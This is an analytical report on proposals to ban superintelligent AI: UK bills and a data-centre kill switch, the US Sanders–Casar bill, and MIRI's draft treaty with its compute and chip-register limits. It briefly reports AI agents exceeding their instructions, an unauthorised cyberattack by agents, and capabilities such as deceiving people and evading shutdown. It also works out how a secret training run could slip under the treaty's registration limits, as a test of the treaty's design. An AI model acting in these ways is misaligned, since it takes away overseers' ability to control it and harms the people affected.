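Parliament had discussed superintelligence several times before Sobel introduced his bill. In a written answer on 3 December 2025, the government accepted that superintelligence was a serious possibility and relied on the AI Security Institute to gather evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). A week later, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, on a motion by the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed (Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025)).

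In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer went further and urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The last two requests became the core of ControlAI's bill. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) shows that Lord Fairfax secured the debate and Lord Leong, a government whip, replied to it.

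Three weeks later, in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a peer cited a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents, saying that over 98% of nations had ratified them. That figure fits the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the best-known nuclear agreement of the 1980s, on intermediate-range missiles, was only between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it collapsed in 2019.

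The same speaker repeated Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee on in vitro fertilisation. The committee's proposal that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days is a good example of Britain setting a standard long before the technology existed. But inspectors can check that limit by counting days, and ControlAI's bill has no comparably simple measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

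On 3 February, Luciana Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect the country. Leong answered that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026)). The government still had no bill to regulate the most advanced systems. When peers asked again about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed instead to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

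### The kill switch

By March, Sobel had proposed a narrower measure with ControlAI's help. This amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers shut down British data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. ControlAI was especially pleased with the amendment's definition of superintelligence, which covered systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The group thought this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

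UK Parliament lists a new Commons version of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* in May and a Lords version in June. Peers then proposed their own kill-switch amendments, so the Commons had probably not accepted Sobel's. According to Mondaq, the Lords amendments would allow ministers to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

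The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access there would not stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is true of a system that runs in an American data centre, but it is a weaker argument against a power to shut down one that runs in Britain, where the government would otherwise have to find another legal power in the middle of an emergency. The amendments could still pass without the government's support, but their prospects are poor.

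### The government's refusal and the odds against the bill

Sobel introduced the full ban under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech in favour of a new law. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs they needed to "take back control", a phrase familiar from the Brexit referendum. The day before, Narayan had told Parliament about several AI agents that exceeded their instructions over the summer, including in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own institute.

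The government refused to support the bill on the day it appeared. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was "exploring" more targeted action on national security. The letter to Burnham followed three days later. Its signatories included the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing", as Stan reports. The letter did not change the government's position.

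Without government support, the bill had almost no chance. The Commons normally reserves only 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, and Ten Minute Rule bills have to wait behind those of the 20 MPs who win a ballot. If the Commons doesn't reach a bill before business ends in the early afternoon, a single MP can block it by calling "object". A bill that requires significant new public spending also needs a separate resolution that only a minister can propose, and this one would require inspectors, regular emergency exercises and a diplomatic programme.

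An earlier AI bill shows how easily such proposals stall. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to regulate AI in March 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records no progress after its formal first reading. Regulation is much easier for a government to accept than a ban with life sentences.

Backbenchers know these odds and often introduce bills to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. Sobel has written of compelling the government "to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". By that standard, the bill partly succeeded as soon as ministers had to state their position on it.

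Sobel was also pursuing a more modest law. He chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in the same month called for a general AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's plan would not require a ban on superintelligence. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee wants stricter rules for riskier systems and no unjustified burdens on business. It also points out that regulators cannot test AI systems before release, and that companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily.

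The Commons listed Sobel's bill for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill was unlikely to get much further. There seems to be no press report of a debate or vote that day. The following week, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described another debate as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on the 13th.

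### What the government offers instead

Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led that debate on 19 November. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a debate for 26 October, so the Commons presumably postponed it. Lake planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", set binding rules for the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to seek international cooperation. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports his argument that regulation had fallen behind the technology.

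The government's language became much more urgent on 30 November, when Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, that AI was at a "tipping point" and could begin to do significant harm. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he quoted the AI Security Institute's conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute was highly uncertain about this. He also said that attackers had probably used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The national cybersecurity agency had received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

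Burnham now wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks
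- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

He adopted the campaigners' proposal to use the G20 presidency, but he has not adopted the ban. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, his principle seems to imply that nobody should build one. The government has not drawn that conclusion, and three of its four guardrails are about detecting and managing risks while development continues.

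ControlAI also does not deserve most of the credit for the change, because ministers had more immediate reasons to act. Burnham had just received the institute's warning, was dealing with a cyberattack on his own government, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. ControlAI had, however, helped make superintelligence a familiar subject in Parliament, which may have made the warning easier to accept.

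Asked about human extinction two days later, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. But he did not support the campaign's remedy, arguing that the long-term answer was to build AI in Britain, "shaped by our values".

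## How far has the idea got in the United States and elsewhere?

A British ban would achieve little unless the countries that build the leading AI systems joined it, and an American ban would matter far more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel introduced his bill. Sanders is a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

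Sanders had previously tried to slow AI down less directly. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The new bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict the technology itself. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later.

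### What the American bill would ban

The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. HK01's Chinese-language article *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban covers owning or funding superintelligence as well as developing or deploying it, so investors could also break the law.

According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, an AI system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. An obedient military system could meet the second test, as it could under the British draft.

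The first test doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field. Chatbots already outperform the average adult at many written tasks, so the choice could decide whether the ban applies soon or only to systems far more capable than today's. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had set a lower threshold in their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covered AI that could "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, which would probably have included human-level AI. The later wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

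The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this part could take effect much sooner. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

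Existing AI has some of these abilities. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July, and any good language model can write a convincing lie. A literal ban on systems that can deceive people could therefore cover most chatbots. The press release suggests a less drastic approach for some precursors, in which a new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities. But nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a model that writes well, so much would depend on how officials and courts interpreted the list.

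### What would stop during the pause

The pause would apply to any AI system whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard reports that the count includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the limit by switching to a different kind of arithmetic. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

GPT-4 was already above this level, as were many later models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same level pose systemic risks, but it lets companies keep developing them under extra rules. The American pause would stop work on the successors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

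It would also affect smaller developers. As a rough calculation, suppose a company has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a design from 2022, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. The threshold is still ten times higher than the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and a specialised model that predicts protein shapes needs far less computation than either.

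During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning adapts a finished model through further training) or deploy one they had not yet released. People could apparently keep using models already on the market. But companies often fix faults by training a model further, which the pause, read literally, would also forbid. If users discovered that a released model would explain how to make a pathogen, its developer might have to withdraw it or rely on filters around it. An exception for safety repairs would help, but regulators would then have to check that a repair did not also make the model more capable.

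The pause has no fixed end date. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The president would appoint the department's head, so the length of the pause would depend heavily on who was president. A president who disliked the pause could appoint people to write weak rules quickly, while one who wanted a long pause could be slow to fill the posts.

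When the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill's bans on superintelligence and its precursors would be permanent.

### Penalties and the rest of the world

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that employees who do not make decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry. This is more lenient than the British draft, under which junior engineers could face the same maximum sentence as directors. The American bill is harsher on companies. The government could dissolve an offending company and seize its assets, which the press release calls "the corporate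 death penalty", whereas the British draft relies mainly on fines.

The department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements that ban superintelligence. The press release also mentions coordination with allies and export controls as ways to stop other countries from building it. The domestic ban and pause would apply even without an agreement. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this.

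The objection that the United States would lose ground to China is stronger against the pause than against the ban. An American company that stopped training ordinary advanced models could lose customers to a Chinese rival within months. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, a country gains nothing by building it first. Someone who doubts that it would kill everyone will see both measures as giving up an advantage.

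### Who supported the bill, and who did not

Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology, though the views of a few employees are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues believe.

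Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, quickly objected to the bill. He said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replied more generally that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right that work on specialised medical systems could mostly continue, but researchers also use large general-purpose models and would have only the existing ones during the pause. Castro's objection is much stronger against the pause than against the ban.

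Even some people who worry about superintelligence did not endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had already called for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to make an enforceable deal on AI. He said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Did the campaign groups write it?

There seems to be no public evidence that ControlAI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute wrote any part of the bill. The sponsors credit none of them in their press release. They promise that knowledgeable scientists will develop the safety rules, but they are referring to advisers to the future department, not to people who drafted the bill. The hostile newsletter that attributed the bill to ControlAI has withdrawn that claim.

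Miotti wrote in September that ControlAI had spent the past few months sharing its own draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, including for defence and economic competitiveness, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would pause much of that other development too. Miotti welcomed their announcement as a sign of momentum but claimed no credit for it. In the same article he called the British bill ControlAI's own, so he would probably have mentioned any role in Sanders and Casar's.

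The American bill resembles ControlAI's British draft in places. Both define superintelligence partly by its ability to defeat a government and restrict its precursors. Staff in Sanders's or Casar's office may have read ControlAI's work, but people concerned about AI risk had discussed these ideas for years, so the similarity does not show where the sponsors found them.

MIRI and FLI had documented links to Sanders's work, but no documented role in drafting this bill. Yudkowsky and Soares helped brief him, and his data centre bill cites FLI's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence, so he probably knew their arguments well.

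Members of Congress had also begun to raise the subject before ControlAI could have briefed many of them. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House committee hearing in June 2025, around the time ControlAI started its American briefings. Representative Jill Tokuda referred to a witness's testimony that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, and asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system. Representative Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

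### ControlAI in Washington, Ottawa and Berlin

ControlAI says its American staff briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the 535 voting members, and more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The meetings with aides probably matter too, because American legislators rely on much larger staffs than British MPs do, and aides often decide which proposals legislators see. But these numbers only measure access, while ControlAI's count of British signatures measures something closer to support.

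The group also asks for more in America than it first asked for in Britain. It asked British lawmakers to sign a statement calling for "binding regulation", but it gave American offices a draft law that bans superintelligence. Miotti presents the ban in terms that a Republican could accept. He says superintelligence would undermine American sovereignty, and he proposes a coalition of strong countries backed by "credible deterrence", which he says "does not mean a global regulator". This matters because Trump has repeatedly opposed what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

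ControlAI's campaign statement for Germany also calls directly for a ban. In April 2026, it said that protecting Germans from superintelligence must be a national security priority and that "Canada should negotiate" an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, with a principle of "trust but verify". The group seems to have adapted a Canadian statement and missed one of the country names. The same page invites members of the House of Lords to sign.

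The mistake is small, but it suggests Germany was not yet a priority. The page lists one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. Its wording is also much stronger than ControlAI's entry in the German lobby register.

More than 30 Canadian lawmakers back the campaign. If they signed the same sentence, their signatures are better evidence of support for a ban than the British ones. Wanting to negotiate a ban is still a weaker commitment than voting for one, because a Canadian lawmaker could sincerely support international talks and oppose banning superintelligence at home until the United States and China agreed to do the same.

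### The bill's chances after the elections

In September, Republicans controlled Congress, and ABC News gave the bill "long odds". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the bill's sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November. Democrats won the House by 259 to 173 or better and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

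Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January. It went to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee in the House and the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee in the Senate. If it goes back to them, their new Democratic chairs will largely decide whether it gets a hearing. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader, defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

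Even with a committee's support, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The figures in the table are for a vote in which every member takes part and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
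| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

These are best-case numbers, because not every Democrat wants a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the bill's release by calling for "basic inspections and safety standards" agreed with China. It is also unclear whether voters want a ban. More than half of those in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but some may have been objecting to a local data centre rather than supporting a ban on superintelligence.

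Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, and the bill's charters are a form of mandatory licensing. At the United Nations in September he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." This remark is weak evidence on its own, because Common Dreams notes that Trump seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning, and he had just announced that government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But he also described AI as a race that America must win, which would make him hostile to a pause whatever he calls the technology.

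His administration does accept some government involvement. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release, and that he later announced plans for an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal AI policy. Vice President JD Vance used stronger language. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The remark did not commit the administration to a law that would stop them.

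### What could pass instead

Restrictions on selling AI chips to China seem more likely to become law than a ban on superintelligence. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and Jeffries have both supported adding them to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. These restrictions would slow AI development in China, but not that of American companies.

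Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists other measures that might attract enough Republican votes to pass. Congress could require companies to protect their models from theft, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He also thinks there may be large majorities for kill switches, and suggests funding a stronger federal AI testing centre through government spending bills. Congress can also question AI companies under oath about their safety tests and what they are training, which doesn't require the president's signature.

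The centre he has in mind already exists inside the Commerce Department, but it has no firm legal basis. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Rep. Trahan's office, would give it one. In a typical incrementalist approach, the draft also sets terms for regulating frontier developers and for independent organisations to verify their work.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Sanders and Casar would forbid AI systems that can build new AI in this way. Trahan's bill would allow such work but give officials much more information about it, which could also help them enforce a ban later. Her Republican co-author,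 Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose the bipartisan support that made it promising.

Some Republicans are still interested in working with Democrats on AI safety. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress after an AI system malfunctions. The caucus wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership in it. That aim fits testing and reporting better than a halt to development.

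Wiblin does not think such measures will be enough. He wants companies to slow down while AI is near human level, to give them time to check what their models are like. He doubts that Congress has the votes to require this. He guesses that overcoming Trump's opposition would take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. After that, he expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan, because the public can understand it immediately.

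There is a good argument for drafting bills that cannot pass yet, because legislators in a crisis would have little time to define superintelligence or decide what to do about fine-tuning. Wiblin expects many of them to know less about AI than the people who work on it now. But a shocking incident could produce a law aimed at the most recent accident instead of the larger danger. The incident might even increase demand for a faster American programme, especially if the AI responsible were Chinese.

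### What China has said

The Chinese government's best-known commitments on AI safety fall well short of a ban. In October 2023, its Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. The following month, China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Neither text calls on any country to stop developing superintelligence. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed FLI's call for a prohibition, but as an individual.

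Anyone who believes that nobody can control superintelligence could read the words about human control as a reason for a ban, but the Chinese government could equally take them as a reason to do more safety research and keep building. Burnham's Manchester Compact contains almost the same principle, and his government opposes a ban.

Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi, who was visiting Washington when the bill came out. Miotti would start with agreements between pairs of countries. He wants the West to use its position in the chip supply chain to detect and deter cheating, but American policy has put some of that influence at risk. Trump's administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. None had shipped by then,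 and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to the country.

Stricter chip controls would preserve this influence, and Wiblin thinks they would strengthen America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty. The controls could also make a treaty harder to reach. Trump says America is far ahead of China and intends to stay there, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to stop was meant to keep them behind.

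## What would MIRI's draft treaty require of states?

Chinese suspicion of American motives would be a serious obstacle to MIRI's draft treaty, which gives the United States and China joint control of the limits on AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the treaty. They think both countries have to stop together, and then make everyone else stop. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted but let others continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

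They did not think either government was worried enough to sign, and wrote the draft so that leaders would have a text ready if that changed. They also sketched a gradual route to the treaty. The two countries would start by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

Article I of the treaty bans states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, and requires them to prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how close to superintelligence developers can safely get, states must also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test an AI for that ability,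 so most of the treaty is about training runs, chips and research.

### Which training runs it would ban

Article IV sorts training runs by size, using limits from Article II.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

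The last rule is mainly for models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had released many of these openly, so no government could recall them. Under the rule, people could keep using them but could not improve them much.

For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show officials all of its training code and data before starting. One American and one Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training techniques from an approved list, and officials could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

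A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training even a fairly small model, and an American official could do the same in China. The treaty forbids inspectors from taking data away, but an expert who has read a rival's training code may remember the useful parts.

The ban starts well below the largest models of 2025. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly and which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Officials could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

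Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and they work faster at lower ones. To stop developers from hiding a large run by changing the precision, the treaty would require them to report either the number of operations their chips actually performed or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever was higher.

### The register of AI chips

Article V applies to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task.

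States would have 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and bring them into facilities that inspectors can visit. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

Owners would keep their chips. They could leave a large data centre where it was if they accepted monitoring, but they might have to move a smaller cluster into a shared facility and use it remotely, much as customers of cloud companies already do.

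Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories. Any factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the United States and China could together cap the number of chips the world makes each year. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members, which would give them a strong reason to join. Under Article VII, inspectors would check what registered chips were being used for. Companies could keep running their existing chatbots but would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

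### Why the limits on chips and training depend on each other

Suppose someone buys 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unregistered, and secretly tries to train a model of the banned size. Each chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues assume that the owner uses 8-bit arithmetic and that the chips average half their maximum speed (50% utilisation). They call this realistic but optimistic.

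- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- Time to reach 10²⁴: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 731 days

The owner would have to run the cluster continuously for two years. Reaching 10²², where monitoring begins, would take about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross that threshold by accident.

The time needed for a secret run of the banned size is the training limit divided by the speed of the cluster, so negotiators could not safely change one limit without the other. If they raised the chip limit to 160 H100s to reduce paperwork for universities, such a run would take only 73 days. It would also take 73 days if they kept the chip limit and cut the training limit to a tenth, so a training limit that looks stricter would be much easier to break in secret.

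The plan for registering chips follows the same logic:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

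Under the registration schedule, states would register most sizes of cluster shortly before a cluster of that size could finish a banned training run. The largest data centres are an exception because they could finish one within hours, but they are hard to hide and governments mostly know where they are. The schedule conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, so a country could follow the schedule for its smallest clusters and still breach the treaty.

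The chip limit gives much weaker protection against further training of existing models. At the same speed, 16 H100s would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for such training in 73 days. Someone with half a million dollars could download an open model and illegally improve it in about that time without owning any registered chips. The draft allows for lowering the chip limit to eight H100s, but this would only double the time to about five months.

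### What researchers could no longer do

These numbers would soon be out of date if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the owner of the 16 chips waited a year, training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 244 days. The owner would finish four months sooner than by starting immediately.

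Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. If such progress continued, people could eventually train dangerous systems on home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor.

Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
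- ways to spread training across many sites to avoid monitoring
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. States could not fund or publish banned research, or let anyone teach it. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise anyone who broke them.

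Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people, since one popular online course in machine learning has been taken by about 4.8 million. The restrictions on chip research could also slow progress in ordinary electronics, because the same manufacturing processes produce chips for phones.

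### Who would make the decisions

Article III would give control to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every decision, and they could admit other countries to the council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, who could serve up to two four-year terms. Other treaty members could suggest changes, but the council would not have to adopt them.

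The technical body could propose new limits on training or chips, and either council member could veto them. In an emergency, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Under Article XIII, officials could test permitted models to see whether the limits were still low enough. Article XIV would allow the council to amend the treaty itself and require a review conference every three years.

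Scher and colleagues argue that the need for agreement protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It does prevent a formal change, but a fixed limit permits more and more capable models as training methods improve. If the research restrictions failed and methods kept improving at the old rate for three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the level at which the American bill's pause would start. Either country could let this happen by refusing to lower the limit. A limit that fell automatically every year unless both countries agreed to keep it would avoid the problem.

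Articles X to XII cover intelligence sharing, inspections, disputes and, as a last resort, attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

### How the treaty would end

Article XV gives the treaty no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, but it would first have to hand over or disable its registered chips and its equipment for making more. Other countries could still use force against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

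These withdrawal rules seem better suited to smaller countries than to the two in charge. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would still have a veto on the council during the 12 months when the council was supposed to supervise the removal of US chips. The draft does not explain how that would work.

The restrictions could also end because people no longer needed them. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades. Researchers might first need, for example, years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments might need strong controls on misuse. None of the treaty's fifteen articles includes these conditions. MIRI intends a conditional ban, but the United States and China would decide the conditions, since together they could lift the ban by amendment at any time and for any reason. FLI's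 statement requires public support before a ban is lifted, but the treaty does not.

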